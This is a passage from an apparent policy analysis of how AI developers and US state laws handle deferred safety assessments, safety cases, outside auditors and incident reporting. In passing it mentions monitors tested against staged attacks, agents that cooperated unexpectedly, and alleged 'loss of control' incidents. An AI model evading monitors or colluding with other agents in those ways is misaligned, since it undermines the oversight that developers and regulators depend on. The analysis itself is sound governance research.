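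OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and another before release. These reviews resemble the hold points at which British nuclear regulators can refuse consent, except that OpenAI reviews its own work. The company has also brought in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

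Transluce's task could expose scenarios that OpenAI has set aside without recording them, but how much the assessors find will depend on their access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Access to staff and internal messages matters because the most informative evidence about TEPCO's deferral came from emails and testimony, not from documents the company had prepared for outsiders.

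### Expiry conditions and continuously updated safety cases

An expiry condition, such as the jump in test scores that Barrett and colleagues suggest, sets when a safety case expires but not what happens next. The condition is much stronger if the developer must then restrict or withdraw the model until it has a valid safety case.

A continuously updated safety case links each claim to evidence that the developer keeps collecting. Suppose a case relies on a monitor catching at least 99% of staged attacks. The developer repeats the test every week, and if the rate falls to 97%, the system flags the claim and every conclusion that depends on it. The developer then learns within a week, instead of at the next annual review, that the monitor is missing three times as many attacks as the case allows.

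Such a system can follow only what the developer measures. It would have helped little with agents that cooperated unexpectedly unless somebody had thought to track communication between them. Automatic updates may also reassure people who no longer check whether the argument makes sense. Google DeepMind committed in February 2025 to keep reviewing and updating its safety cases after release, and a company body must approve each case before general availability. This makes someone responsible for the work, but the announcement set no fixed interval for the later reviews.

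OpenAI is less far along. It said in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says the company is still working on a framework to codify its practices. By November OpenAI was using safety cases in some form, but it still had not set a date for the revision of its Preparedness Framework that it promised on 18 August. That promise is itself a deferral, with an owner and a good deal of interim protection but no consequence if OpenAI fails to keep it.

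On 1 December InfoCom reported that OpenAI had proposed industry-wide thresholds. A company would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each one. Every developer would face the same requirement, which addresses Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds, so for now a company would face no consequence for passing one without adequate safeguards.

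### Review duties in California, New York and Illinois

State laws could provide the outside enforcement that voluntary frameworks lack. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

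New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue over $500 million. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

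| Arrangement | Owner | Date or trigger | Consequence | Interim protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry condition | The developer | A date or measurable change | Only if the model's use must stop | None by itself |
| Continuously updated safety case | The developer | A change in the evidence | Depends on the developer's rules | Early warning |
| SB 53 | The developer | Yearly review, and 15 days after an incident | Civil penalties | None by itself |
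| RAISE Act | The developer | 72 hours after an incident | Fines | None by itself |
| SB 315 | An independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | An outsider's findings | None by itself |

These laws do more to make developers explain deferrals than to end them. Under SB 53, a company can remove a promise from its framework as long as it publishes its reasons. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework could find full compliance even if the framework defers a serious risk.

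A company can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that the law covers. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI addresses them in its Frontier Governance Framework, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Companies have good reasons to separate the two, since they might promise less if every goal were enforceable. But the separation recreates the nuclear distinction between commitments inside and outside the licensing basis, and postponed assessments may end up outside the document that the law covers.

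Annual deadlines are also slow for AI. The first Illinois audits will come at least 17 months after the Hugging Face break-in, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. The short reporting deadlines are more useful, because an incident can reveal that a company postponed something it should not have. Developers would first have to recognise and record incidents. The Decoder reports that METR, after documenting dozens of further incidents across the major developers, has called on companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and investigate the worst cases.

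OpenAI moved in this direction in September, when it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a formal reporting framework (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). According to ITPro, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The courts may eventually impose a consequence that none of the frameworks included, but only for harm that has already happened.

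### Six cases and no public register

These deferrals are too few and too recent to give a reliable success rate. Of the six postponed items in the earlier table, the developers completed two when the trigger arrived. Even if those six were a random sample, the true share of deferred items completed when triggered could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

These cases are not a random sample, because they come from three companies that publish unusually detailed policies and are prominent because critics or the companies themselves drew attention to them. As with accident reports, the sample is missing the postponed assessments that engineers completed without publicity.

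The oldest of the three frameworks is little more than three years old. The NRC's work on clogged strainers would have looked like a success after six years and a failure after twenty, so judgments of any one AI deferral could still change. AI models also change much faster than reactors, and a framework can become outdated before a postponed assessment is due.

A public register of deferred assessments would provide better evidence of what became of them. Each entry would need a number that stayed the same across versions of a framework, along with the deferral's date, trigger and outcome. Nuclear regulators keep such records for generic issues, which is why outsiders can criticise how long those issues take to resolve. For AI, a reader has to compare successive documents to find missing promises, and a missing promise may mean that the developer kept it, moved it to another policy or gave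 it up.
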